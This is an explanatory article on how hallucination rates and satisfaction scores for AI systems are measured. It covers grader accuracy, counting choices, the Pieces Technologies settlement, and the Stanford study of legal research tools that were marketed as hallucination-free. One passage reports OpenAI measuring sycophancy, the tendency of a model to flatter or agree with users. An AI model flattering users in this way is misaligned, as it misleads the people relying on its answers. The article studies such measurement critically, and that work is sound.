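# Hallucination rates and user satisfaction in deployed AI systems: how they are measured and how far reported figures can be trusted

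## What hallucination rates and satisfaction scores measure

AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever a user types. This text is often true, but it sometimes contains false or unfounded statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Companies, laboratories and governments publish figures for how often hallucinations occur. Many of them also publish satisfaction scores, which record how much users or staff liked the output.

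A factual error is a statement that is false about the world, whatever source the system was given. An assistant makes one if it answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. An unsupported statement is one that the supplied or cited source does not back, whether or not it is true. For example, suppose an assistant is given the minutes of a meeting at which a committee approved a budget, and it writes in its summary that the committee approved the budget unanimously. If nothing in the minutes shows that the vote was unanimous, the summary contains an unsupported statement.

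### Two senses of one word

"Hallucination" once meant text with no grounding in the input. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the term widened as models improved, until many papers used it for any fluent content that is factually wrong. Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) now separate "factuality" hallucinations, which conflict with world knowledge, from "faithfulness" hallucinations, which depart from the prompt or the supplied text. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reports an approval. That summary contradicts both the source and the facts, so it counts as a hallucination under either definition.

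*AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) put 230 financial questions to 18 AI agents (language models equipped with tools such as web search) and had another AI system check each claim, once against the material the agent had retrieved and once against outside evidence. One agent correctly defined "cost of capital" although it had retrieved nothing on the subject, so the claim was true but unsupported. Another wrote that inflation averaged roughly 3% from 1915 to 1970, which was supported by the reading notes it had retrieved on Benjamin Graham's *The Intelligent Investor* but was false. The book gives about 2.5% for the period and uses 3% as an assumption about the future.

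*AgenticFinBench* counts a claim as a hallucination only if it lacks support and outside evidence refutes it. The rate therefore misses errors that an agent copies from a bad source, as the paper acknowledges. If the researchers had counted every unsupported claim, between 43% and 91% of the claims they flagged would have been true, depending on the agent.

Whether unsupported claims count as hallucinations can greatly change a headline figure. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, studied eight systems that retrieve passages of law and write answers from them. On questions about the EU's data protection regulation, 36.2% of one system's answers had at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. When only contradicted claims were counted, the figure was 5.3%. The two rates are not fully comparable. For some of the other systems, the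 rate for contradicted claims alone is higher than the combined rate, which could not happen if the first count were a subset of the second, so the two probably rest on different comparisons.

### The choices behind a rate

A hallucination rate also depends on the prompts used to measure it. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) reports errors in 31.4% of answers drawn from real conversations with 25 models, but 60% on questions about mathematics and numbers. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the document published with the model to describe its tests. For the later GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead used conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors, and warned that these were not representative of its traffic. The same model should have a higher error rate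 on the flagged conversations than on ordinary ones.

A fixed set of prompts also only approximates live use. OpenAI measured sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with the user) in GPT-5 both on fixed prompts and in live use. On fixed prompts, the score was 64% lower than for the older GPT-4o. In an A/B test, where randomly chosen users get the new version and the rest keep the old one, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The agreement between the two methods is reassuring for sycophancy, but GPT-5's system card has no matching live test for hallucinations.

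Product settings matter as much as prompts. Web search is one such setting, and OpenAI ran some of its GPT-5 tests with search on and again with it off. Another is the software a model runs inside, which controls the tools it has and the text it sees. In *AgenticFinBench*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash hallucinated in 13.0% of its answers inside one such program and in 41.7% inside another. A rate reported with only the model's name therefore leaves out much of what was tested.

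Hallucination rates also differ in how severe an error must be to count. OpenAI's rate per claim for GPT-5 includes minor and major errors, while its rate per answer counts only answers with a major error, so neither rate can be converted into the other. *HalluScore* (2026), which used human annotators to label answers, does not count an answer as a hallucination if it is cautious, or if it is right on the main point but wrong in a detail, though the annotators record the wrong passage separately.

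A model's error rate depends on which questions are counted, especially if the model often declines to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives results for two small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained (declined to give a specific answer) on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. Across all questions, o4-mini's error rate is nearly three times that of gpt-5-thinking-mini, but across only the questions each model attempted, the rates are 76% and 54%. Some leaderboards instead divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions a model did not answer correctly.

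Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025) warn in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* that telling a system to admit when it doesn't know can make it decline questions it has the material to answer. They recommend measuring how often that happens as well as how often the system invents something.

### Wrong claims and wrong answers

The choice of what to count causes more confusion than any other. A claim-level rate is the share of individual factual claims that are wrong, while a response-level rate is the share of answers with at least one wrong claim.

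If a company's AI system makes eight claims per answer and has a claim-level error rate of 2%, its response-level rate could be anywhere from 2% to 16%, and nobody could tell which without seeing how the errors cluster. Eight claims is realistic, since *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from OpenAI's GPT-5 tests, shows averages of 5.9 to 7.7 correct claims per answer. In 1,000 such answers, 160 of the 8,000 claims are false. The response-level rate is 2% if every claim is wrong in 20 answers, 4% if the errors come in clusters of four, and 16% if each error is in a different answer. If errors fall independently, an answer has a 0.98 to the 8th power, or 85.1%, chance of containing none, so 14.9% of answers contain at least one.

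The response-level rate also depends on answer length. Doubling the answers to 16 claims, with errors still independent, raises it to 27.6% without changing the claim-level rate. In *AgenticFinBench*, two agents each had at least one hallucination in 41.7% of their answers. One made about 127 claims per answer and got 0.62% of them wrong; the other made about 39 and got 2.38% wrong. If errors were independent and answers equal in length, the response-level rates would have been about 55% and 61%. The lower observed rate suggests some clustering of errors, though uneven answer lengths would also reduce it.

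Das and colleagues published the full distribution of unsupported claims per answer for their systems. The system with the 36.2% rate gave 149 answers, of which 95 had no unsupported claims, 32 had one, and a single answer had eight. A lawyer might reasonably worry more about the answer with eight than about several of the 32, but a reader could not tell from either rate that it exists.

A model can also lower its claim-level rate by saying less. To limit this, *HalluHard* (2026) samples five claims from each answer, which stops long answers from dominating the average. A model that sticks to safe, dull claims still gets a lower rate.

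### Who grades, and how well

Checking thousands of claims by hand is slow, so most published rates now come from an AI grader, a language model that judges whether another model's claims are correct. Two numbers describe the grader's accuracy: sensitivity, the share of real errors it catches, and specificity, the share of correct claims it marks as correct.

When errors are rare, a grader's specificity matters most. A grader with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity would catch 128 of the 160 errors in the 8,000 claims above, but it would also flag about 157 of the 7,840 correct claims. The reported error rate would be 3.6% instead of the true 2%, and more than half of the flags would be mistakes. Statisticians can correct the rate if they know the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

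Human graders also miss errors. *K-FinHallu* (2026) estimates a hallucination rate of 21.9% for a deployed financial assistant. Assessors had flagged 960 of 2,265 answers for faults of any kind, including outdated reference documents. Experts then inspected 434 of the 960 and confirmed 224 (51.6%) as hallucinations, and the researchers applied that share to all 960. The estimate holds if the inspected answers resembled the uninspected ones and the first assessors missed no hallucinations.

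Often nobody knows the true answer, so researchers report how often graders agree instead. Raw agreement overstates graders' reliability when nearly all claims are correct, because two graders who each pass 95% of claims at random will agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If two graders each pass 95% of claims and agree on 92%, their kappa is only 0.16. In *AgenticFinBench*, the AI grader and human experts also agreed about 92% of the time on whether the retrieved material backed a claim, but kappa was 0.81 because the verdicts were split more evenly. Two experts agreed with each other 93% of the time, so the AI grader agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other.

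Rudd and colleagues note that AI graders can be biased towards long answers, lists and their own output. Zhou and colleagues tested for bias towards a grader's own output because the model that scored answer quality also powered four of the agents. They had an unrelated model rescore a sample and found a difference of 0.11 points on a 100-point scale, too small to distinguish from zero.

### What satisfaction scores record

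Satisfaction scores need no fact-checker. They come from asking people, or from watching what people do.

| Measure | Whose view it records, and when | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs rating | Users who choose to click approval or disapproval, just after an answer | Everyone who clicks nothing, and errors the user did not notice |
| Customer satisfaction score (CSAT) | Customers who complete a short survey after a conversation; usually the share who pick the top ratings | Customers who ignore the survey or give up before it appears |
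| Net promoter score | Customers who rate from 0 to 10, every few months or after a purchase, how likely they are to recommend the product; the share giving 9 or 10 minus the share giving 0 to 6 | Any particular answer, since price and brand weigh on the score too |
| Pairwise preference | A user or paid rater who sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better | Whether either answer was any good |
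| Staff survey | Employees, usually during or at the end of a workplace trial | The quality of the work itself, and time savings that staff misjudge |
| Retention | No one's stated view; the company counts users who return after a set period | Why they return, including having no alternative at work |

People who answer may differ from people who do not, which causes non-response bias. The direction of this bias is not always obvious. Rudd and colleagues note that user feedback on AI systems tends to skew towards bad experiences.

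A more fundamental problem is that none of these measures tests whether the answer was true. People usually ask an assistant a question because they do not know the answer, so they are poorly equipped to catch a mistake stated confidently. Experts do better. Zhou and colleagues had financial experts compare pairs of answers in which fact-checking had reversed the order of the scores. The experts agreed with the fact-checked order in 66.1% of pairs and with the original order in 19.9%. But on randomly chosen pairs, two experts agreed only 71% of the time.

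This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a number measures what it is said to measure. A thumbs rating is decent evidence that the people who clicked liked an answer, but weak evidence that the answer was accurate. Hallucination rates can also lack construct validity, for instance when the prompts look nothing like what users ask. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and found that only about half offered any evidence of construct validity. Rudd and colleagues suggest comparing test scores with satisfaction surveys inside the product, and treat high scores alongside unhappy users as a sign of unrepresentative prompts. High scores and happy users don't rule out errors, though, because both the users and the grader can miss them.

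### Tracking one product and comparing two

A company can still use a biased measure to track whether its product is improving. With the earlier grader, which has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, a new version that halves the true error rate from 2% to 1% lowers the reported rate from 3.6% to 2.8%. The reported rate moves in the right direction but shows a 22% reduction instead of 50%. This works as long as the prompts, settings, definition of an error and grader stay the same, and the new version's style doesn't change in a way that affects how the grader scores it.

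All of that varies between companies. Suppose a rival's product also gets 2% of its claims wrong, but the rival's grader has 60% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity. The rival will report 1.7%, and its product will appear to make half as many errors even though the two are equally accurate. Satisfaction scores have the same weakness, since a survey shown only after a resolved complaint will produce higher scores than one shown after every conversation.

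Even one company's scores can stop being comparable over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions readers that they should generally not compare its safety scores with those in earlier cards, because graders, datasets and policies change. Running the old model again under the new test solves this problem.

Chance also limits how precise these figures can be. Estimating a score of about 80% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 246 test items, by the standard formula that Rudd and colleagues give. Estimating a 2% error rate to within half a point takes about 3,000, and more if the items are claims from the same answers, since those tend to be wrong together. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Zhou and colleagues did use them, and they tested all 18 agents on the same 230 questions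 with the same grading method. When they ranked the agents by response-level hallucination rate, only 2 of the 17 gaps between neighbouring agents were large enough to rule out chance.

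## Pieces Technologies and a claimed error rate below 1 in 100,000

The lower the error rate a company claims, the more answers someone has to check to support it. Pieces Technologies, a healthcare software firm in Dallas, advertised a rate below 1 in 100,000 for the worst errors in its AI summaries of hospital patients' records. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the firm and called its figures "likely inaccurate", but Pieces stood by them.

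### The advertised rates

Pieces' software condenses each hospital patient's electronic health record into a "working summary". Doctors, nurses and case managers use these summaries at shift handovers and to plan discharges. The software also drafts progress notes, in which staff record how a patient is doing.

In August 2023 Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written its millionth summary, after seven months and more than 72,000 patients. The firm reported a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%, guaranteed a low rate in its contracts, and said it was on track for less than one error per million summaries. By November, Pieces Technologies' *Pieces Pioneers "Sculpted AI" for Health Systems using Amazon Bedrock* (2023) gave an "observed" rate of less than 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, which is a hundredth of the August figure. The November announcement does not explain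 how either figure was measured.

The August announcement also gives the rate as "<.001" with no percent sign, which means below 0.1%. The November figure has the same digits with a percent sign added. The hundredfold difference could be a real improvement in the software or a typing error, and a hospital could not tell which from the two announcements.

According to Healthcare Dive, the settlement refers to advertised rates of under 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and under 1 in 100,000 for "severe" ones. These limits are equal, and both claims could be true, but a buyer can't tell from them how a critical error differs from a severe one.

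In August Pieces also compared its rate with the results of studies that had found serious factual errors in as many as 10% of patients' medical records. This comparison makes the software look better than it should, because Pieces checks its summaries against the medical record and counts only statements the record doesn't support. If a record lists the wrong allergy and the summary repeats it, the summary contains a factual error that Pieces wouldn't count as a hallucination.

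### The settlement and the firm's objections

Paxton's office brought its allegations under the Texas law against deceptive trade practices, which allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). The office alleged that the advertised metrics may have deceived hospitals about how accurate and safe the products were. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the products.

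The two sides signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, in which a company accepts obligations without admitting that it broke the law. Pieces paid no penalty. It denied wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately.

Pieces also objected to the attorney general's press release. In a statement carried by Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it said that the agreement never mentions the safety of its products and that there was no evidence of a risk to the public. It said the agreement dealt only with how it reported hallucination rates under its own severity classification. Pieces had spent several years building that classification because the industry had no standard one for summaries of hospital stays. The company said it had signed the agreement to advance the discussion about oversight of clinical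 AI, which it supports.

The firm's complaint has some force, because "likely inaccurate" is not a measurement and Paxton's office did not answer when Healthcare Dive asked how it had investigated. But a Pieces spokesperson said the firm had given investigators an interview and extensive documents, including its calculations. The investigators therefore had much more information than the firm's customers did, and they still doubted the figure, though the true rate cannot be determined from the public record.

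The agreement requires Pieces to disclose how it defines and calculates any accuracy metric it advertises. Pieces could also comply with this requirement by no longer advertising such a metric. It must also tell current and future customers about any uses of its products that it knows are or may be harmful, notify its directors and employees of the agreement, and submit to compliance monitoring. The terms last five years, though Pieces can ask the attorney general to end them after one.

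Troutman Pepper (2024), a law firm, described the case as the first settlement in which a state applied consumer-protection law to generative AI. Some legal research companies had also used accuracy as a selling point, advertising their tools as free of hallucinations. Smarter Technologies bought Pieces in 2025, and its affiliate SmarterDx says the software has produced more than 10 million documents.

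### How Pieces checked its summaries

Pieces calls its checking system SafeRead, and a spokesperson described to Healthcare Dive how it works. The system picks summaries at random, and an "adversarial" AI, set up to find fault with another system's output, compares them with the medical record and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviews the flagged summaries, decides whether the errors are real and severe, and corrects them.

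This design deals with the false alarms that AI graders raise when errors are rare, because the physician can throw them out.

The physician never sees the summaries that the AI passes, so cannot catch the errors it misses. If the AI catches half of the severe hallucinations, the measured rate will be half the true one. The firm could estimate this shortfall by having physicians read a random sample of those summaries, but the spokesperson described no such step.

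It also matters whether Pieces counts errors before or after the physician corrects them. A rate counted after correction would describe only the reviewed summaries, and most hospital staff would presumably be reading summaries that the system never picked for review.

### How many checks the claim needs

Suppose physicians read *n* randomly chosen summaries, miss nothing, and find no severe hallucinations. The true rate could still be above zero, because the sample may have contained none by chance. If the true rate is *p* and errors in different summaries are independent, the probability of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

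To find the highest error rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with finding no errors in *n* checked items, statisticians usually set the chance of that result, (1 − *p*)^*n*, to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three.

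Supporting a rate below 1 in 100,000 would therefore require physicians to read about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. The table applies the same rule to each of Pieces' public figures.

| Pieces' figure | Clean checks needed | Summaries generated by then |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% (August 2023) | 3,000 | 1 million |
| Below 0.001% (November 2023) | 300,000 | 2 million |
| Below 1 in a million (the firm's target) | 3 million | 5.4 million (September 2024) |

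The August claim would have been fairly easy to support, but supporting the November claim required checking 15% of all the software's output to that point and finding no errors. If only the improved version counted, the check had to cover about 30% of the output since August.

These are minimum numbers. If the physicians find one severe hallucination, they need about 474,000 checks to support the same claim, or about 630,000 if they find two. If an AI screens the summaries first and catches only half of the severe errors, the number of clean results needed doubles from 300,000 to 600,000. Even a firm whose true rate is 1 in 200,000, half the claimed limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 summaries without an error.

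The 5.4 million in the table is the number of summaries the software had generated, according to a financing announcement (Pieces Technologies, 2024). None of the firm's announcements from 2023 and 2024 gives the number checked. Suppose a company checks 20,000 summaries and finds 20 severe errors, a rate of 1 in 1,000. If it divides those 20 errors by 5.4 million generated summaries, it gets 1 in 270,000, because it has treated every unchecked summary as free of severe errors. There is no evidence that Pieces did this, but readers can't rule it out without knowing how many summaries were checked.

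Checking 300,000 summaries by hand would be very expensive. In a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the health AI company Mendel, a trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label one AI-generated summary, according to Clinical Trials Arena. At that pace, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or a year's work for about 230 people. Someone looking only for severe errors would be faster, but even at ten minutes per summary, the work would take 50,000 hours. The clinicians also missed some hallucinations that Mendel's detection software found.

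Hippocratic AI has carried out a review on this scale. Its AI agent talks to patients about follow-up care and health education, and 6,234 licensed clinicians helped to evaluate more than 307,000 calls. However, those calls covered four versions of the product. If the company had split them evenly, each version would have had about 77,000, and finding no errors in one version's calls would support a claimed error rate below roughly 1 in 26,000.

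### Severity classes and units

It makes sense to grade errors by severity because some can do more harm than others. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) gives the example of a system that summarises a conversation between a doctor and a patient. If the summary wrongly says that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong care, but the same mistake about the patient's wife would probably have no effect.

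Severity classes become a problem when a firm publishes a rate for the most severe class but not the definition of that class. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models read Indian outpatient prescriptions, reports severity more informatively. It gives a separate count for each of three classes: invented medications, which can directly harm a patient; invented clinical values, which can mislead a doctor; and invented administrative details, which are wrong but not dangerous. It gives no combined rate, partly because a rate alone does not show whether it is based on a few events or many.

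A 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* has enough detail to show how much these choices matter. Clinicians read 450 notes that GPT-4 had written from transcripts of medical consultations, and labelled all 12,999 sentences. According to TORTUS, the clinical AI company behind the study, the clinicians found 191 hallucinated sentences and rated 84 of them as major.

That is 42 hallucinated sentences for every 100 notes, or 1.47% of sentences. Counting only major hallucinations lowers the rate to 0.65%. Assuming, for illustration, an average of 15 words per sentence, the rate of major hallucinations per word is 0.043%. A stricter definition that counted only one in ten of these would lower it to about 4 per 100,000 words. Together, these changes in counting reduce the rate by a factor of about 10,000 without any change to the notes.

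Pieces stated its target per summary, a natural unit for a hospital, so it probably gained little from its choice of unit. If its summaries contained hallucinations as often as the GPT-4 notes did, the low rate would have to come almost entirely from counting only severe hallucinations, and fewer than one hallucination in 42,000 could be severe. The clinicians in the study rated 44% of the GPT-4 hallucinations as major. Even if Pieces' software hallucinated a hundred times less often, only about one hallucination in 420 could be severe. Either the software was far more reliable than GPT-4 was in this study, "severe" was defined very narrowly, the checks missed errors, or some combination of these is true.

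The comparison is rough. The GPT-4 notes came from 18 experimental configurations, some of which were presumably worse than anything a company would release. Writing up a conversation is also a different task from condensing a hospital record. But these differences would have to be enormous to explain such a large gap.

### What reviewers find in newer systems

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the doctor's note, have since spread widely, and independent reviewers find error rates far higher than 1 in 100,000. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the Canadian province had approved 20 vendors of AI scribes. Evaluators had tested each system on two simulated consultations. Nine of the 20 systems hallucinated patient information, 12 recorded something incorrectly, and 17 missed key details about the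 patient's mental health, according to *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*.

If each system wrote one note per consultation, at least 9 of the 40 notes, or 22.5%, contained a hallucination. Two consultations are far too few to rank the vendors, and these counts do not separate dangerous errors from trivial ones. But they do show that hallucinations were common in approved products.

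A hallucination rate does not count omissions, which are just as important. A summary that leaves out a drug allergy may be as dangerous as one that invents a diagnosis. In the GPT-4 study, clinicians judged that 3.45% of transcript sentences contained information that the notes should have included but did not.

In Pieces' August 2023 announcement, the chief medical officer of a customer hospital also praised the low percentage of edits that clinicians had made to the summaries. But few edits may not mean few errors. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* (2025) compared physicians' accounts of hospital stays with accounts by an AI system built into the health record. The AI's accounts needed less editing to approach a set standard of quality, yet they contained more invented statements. Clinicians who are short of time may also leave a summary unedited because they haven't checked it.

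Trials in working hospitals are usually too small to measure the rate of very rare errors. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a trial in which physicians used AI-generated text in their final notes for 57% of 384 discharges, and 100 of the summaries received detailed safety feedback. Even if reviewers had found no harmful errors in those 100, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the harmful error rate at 3%, which is 3,000 times the rate Pieces advertised.

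## Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions for filing a court brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Over the following months LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which have long dominated US legal research, launched AI research tools and told lawyers that these guarded against invented cases. A Stanford-led team then tested three of the tools and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of their answers. Much of the later argument was about what each side had counted.

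### What the vendors promised

In its October 2023 announcement launching Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", meaning citations that users can click to open the source. Read narrowly, the phrase means only that the cited documents exist. They may not support the sentences that cite them, and the answer as a whole can still be wrong. The company made a weaker claim about the answers themselves in the same announcement, saying that the product "minimizes the risk of invented content, or hallucinations".

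The promise is also limited to linked citations, so an invented case cited without a link would not break it. LexisNexis's chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, explained that if a citation has no link, the company could not validate it, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024).

Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, went further and said that its assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate,'" because it answered from reliable data or not at all. Thomson Reuters wrote of its own research tool, "We avoid [hallucinations] by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw", its legal database. But in the same piece it advised lawyers to check the sources and treat the results as a starting point, as LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* points out.

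These claims rested on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and passes them to the language model along with the question. Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, said on a LawSites podcast in February 2024 that this "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". He added that the company did not often see a made-up case name or statute, so by "nearly zero" he probably meant fabrications of that kind, not errors in general.

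### How the Stanford team counted

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools and, for comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4. They publicly registered their 202 questions in March 2024, before the test, to show that they had not picked questions the tools got wrong.

Eighty of the questions covered general legal research, including bar exam problems and well-established rules such as the four factors of fair use. Another 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 rested on a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

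A grader first looked for false statements. If a response contained any, even one that did not matter to the question, the response counted as hallucinated. If the tool refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant, the response counted as incomplete.

If everything in the answer was true, the grader checked the citations. The grader marked the answer accurate if its sources supported the key claims, incomplete if a key claim had no citation, and hallucinated if a cited source did not support the claim. In the paper's example, an answer correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but counts as hallucinated because it cites Miranda v. Arizona, which is about police questioning.

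The resulting rate is the share of responses that contain a factual error or an unsupported statement. To check the grading, a fourth person who had not seen the first three graders' labels regraded 48 answers and agreed on 41 (85.4%), with a kappa of 0.77. Disagreement on about one answer in seven is a good reason not to give much weight to differences of a few percentage points.

The table uses the counts in the paper's appendix. The last column is calculated from them and leaves out incomplete answers.

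| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) | 47% |

Stanford HAI's announcement, *AI on Trial*, gives Westlaw's rate as more than 34%, but 66 out of 202 is 32.7%. The researchers reworded a few questions after registering them, and excluding those questions lowers the rates to 31% for Westlaw and 16% for Lexis+ AI.

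Ask Practical Law AI has the same overall hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. When it did give one, it hallucinated more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI did.

GPT-4 answered from its training data alone and was instructed not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". These conditions probably raised its hallucination rate and made the legal tools look better by comparison. A lawyer using ChatGPT at the time could have left out the instruction not to hedge.

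Answer length also affects the comparison, as it does for any response-level rate. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long as Westlaw's, and errors had arisen independently at an unchanged rate per word, about 31% of its complete answers would have contained a hallucination instead of 21%. Length could explain a little under half of the gap between the two products. For lawyers, that hardly excuses Westlaw's higher rate, since longer answers also take longer to check.

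### Real citations in wrong answers

The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered Luther v. Locke, a real case that a different judge had decided in a federal court in Virginia. The citation linked to a genuine opinion, as LexisNexis had promised, but the answer was still wrong.

Other errors were harder to spot. Lexis+ AI described a rule on searching a driver's car as current law and cited People v. Lopez, the case in which California's supreme court overturned that rule. On a pilot question that the team left out of the results, it gave an outdated legal standard for abortion restrictions. The case it cited was real and had not been overturned, but it discussed an older case that had been.

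Magesh and colleagues argue that the narrow definition leads to absurd results, since a tool that answered every question with a link to Brown v. Board of Education would have a perfect record on "hallucination-free" citations. They also consider a real but misleading citation potentially more dangerous than an invented one, because a lawyer can detect an invented case by searching for it but has to read and understand a real one to see that the citation is misleading.

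The team compared each hallucinated answer with the documents the tool had retrieved. Failure to find the best sources contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations. For Westlaw, the most common cause was faulty reasoning, at 61%. The documents were often relevant but the model misread them, so a better search engine would have done little to prevent these errors. Several answers gave the opposite of what a court had decided, and one claimed that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which a state court cannot do.

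The tools could also still invent material outright. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist, which is hard to reconcile with the claim "We avoid [hallucinations]", even on a narrow reading.

### The vendors' replies

The researchers' first published results, in May 2024, did not include Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. The only Thomson Reuters product they had tested was Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a collection of practical guides and checklists instead of the full body of case law. Thomson Reuters objected that the product was not designed for the use the researchers made of it. Greg Lambert, head of knowledge services at a law firm, asked Westlaw's tool one of the study's sample questions and got a correct answer where Practical Law's tool had failed.

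The criticism of the comparison was fair, but Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers' three requests for access to the Westlaw product. The company gave them access after the first results came out, and they ran the same questions on the product in late May. The Westlaw product gave more than twice as many accurate answers as the Practical Law tool, but also nearly twice as many hallucinated ones.

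Thomson Reuters then published a reply by Dahn, who reported accuracy of about 90% in the company's own tests, "based on how our customers use it". Two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford team found more errors partly because it asked questions of a kind that Westlaw's customers rarely or never ask.

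The appendix allows a partial check of this explanation. The false-premise questions and the requests for simple facts are the most obviously artificial, but removing them raises Westlaw's hallucination rate from 33% to 37%. On the 20 questions about well-established legal rules, Westlaw hallucinated nine times, GPT-4 once and Lexis+ AI never. Dahn did not name the unusual types, so the explanation could still hold for some of the other questions, such as bar exam problems, which may not closely resemble a customer's query.

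Stanford and Thomson Reuters probably also defined accuracy differently. The Stanford figure of 42% excludes correct answers that lacked a citation for a key claim or cited the wrong source. Thomson Reuters did not publish its questions or grading rules, so readers cannot tell how many such answers it counted as accurate. *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, 2024), a later essay, treats a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer as an error with a low risk of harm, because a lawyer who reads the source will notice it.

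Dahn also proposed dropping the word "hallucination", because people often use it to mean only fabrication, and customers care at least as much about real cases that do not fit the question. This is close to the Stanford team's view. Customers had submitted more than 1.5 million questions by then, so even at 90% accuracy about 150,000 answers would have been inaccurate. Dahn accepted that lawyers would still have to check every answer even if the error rate were 1%.

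Pfeifer of LexisNexis told LawSites that the researchers had used a wider definition of hallucination and that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate, but did not give the figure. The study does not cover the new version of Lexis+ AI that the company released in late April, after the test.

LexisNexis also used the study as advertising. *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* promotes Lexis+ AI as giving accurate answers at more than three times the rate of the Thomson Reuters product, meaning Ask Practical Law AI. The later and fairer comparison is with Westlaw's research tool, and there the ratio is about 1.5.

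Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions to test whether retrieval had solved the problem of hallucination, as the vendors had suggested, and the test is convincing for that purpose. They did not claim to have measured how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in practice, which depends on what customers ask, and only the vendors know that.

### Quiet changes to the wording

According to LLRX, LexisNexis changed "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" in the title of a 2024 blog post originally called "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations", and removed the opening paragraph, which had repeated the promise. In its response to the Stanford study, the company quotes its description of the product at launch as "authority-backed linked legal citations". The launch announcement had "hallucination-free" where the quotation has "authority-backed".

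At least one lawyer who filed a brief with false citations quoted the deleted paragraph to the court as a reason for having trusted the product. The court fined the lawyer $3,500. Magesh and colleagues had warned that vendors could also face legal claims over unsubstantiated advertising, and the Texas attorney general made a similar allegation against Pieces.

### The Vals reports and the missing vendors

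The Stanford team had to paste each question into the products by hand, partly because LexisNexis's terms of service forbid automated access. Newer products such as Harvey were harder to obtain. Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, avoids these obstacles by testing only products whose makers agree to take part.

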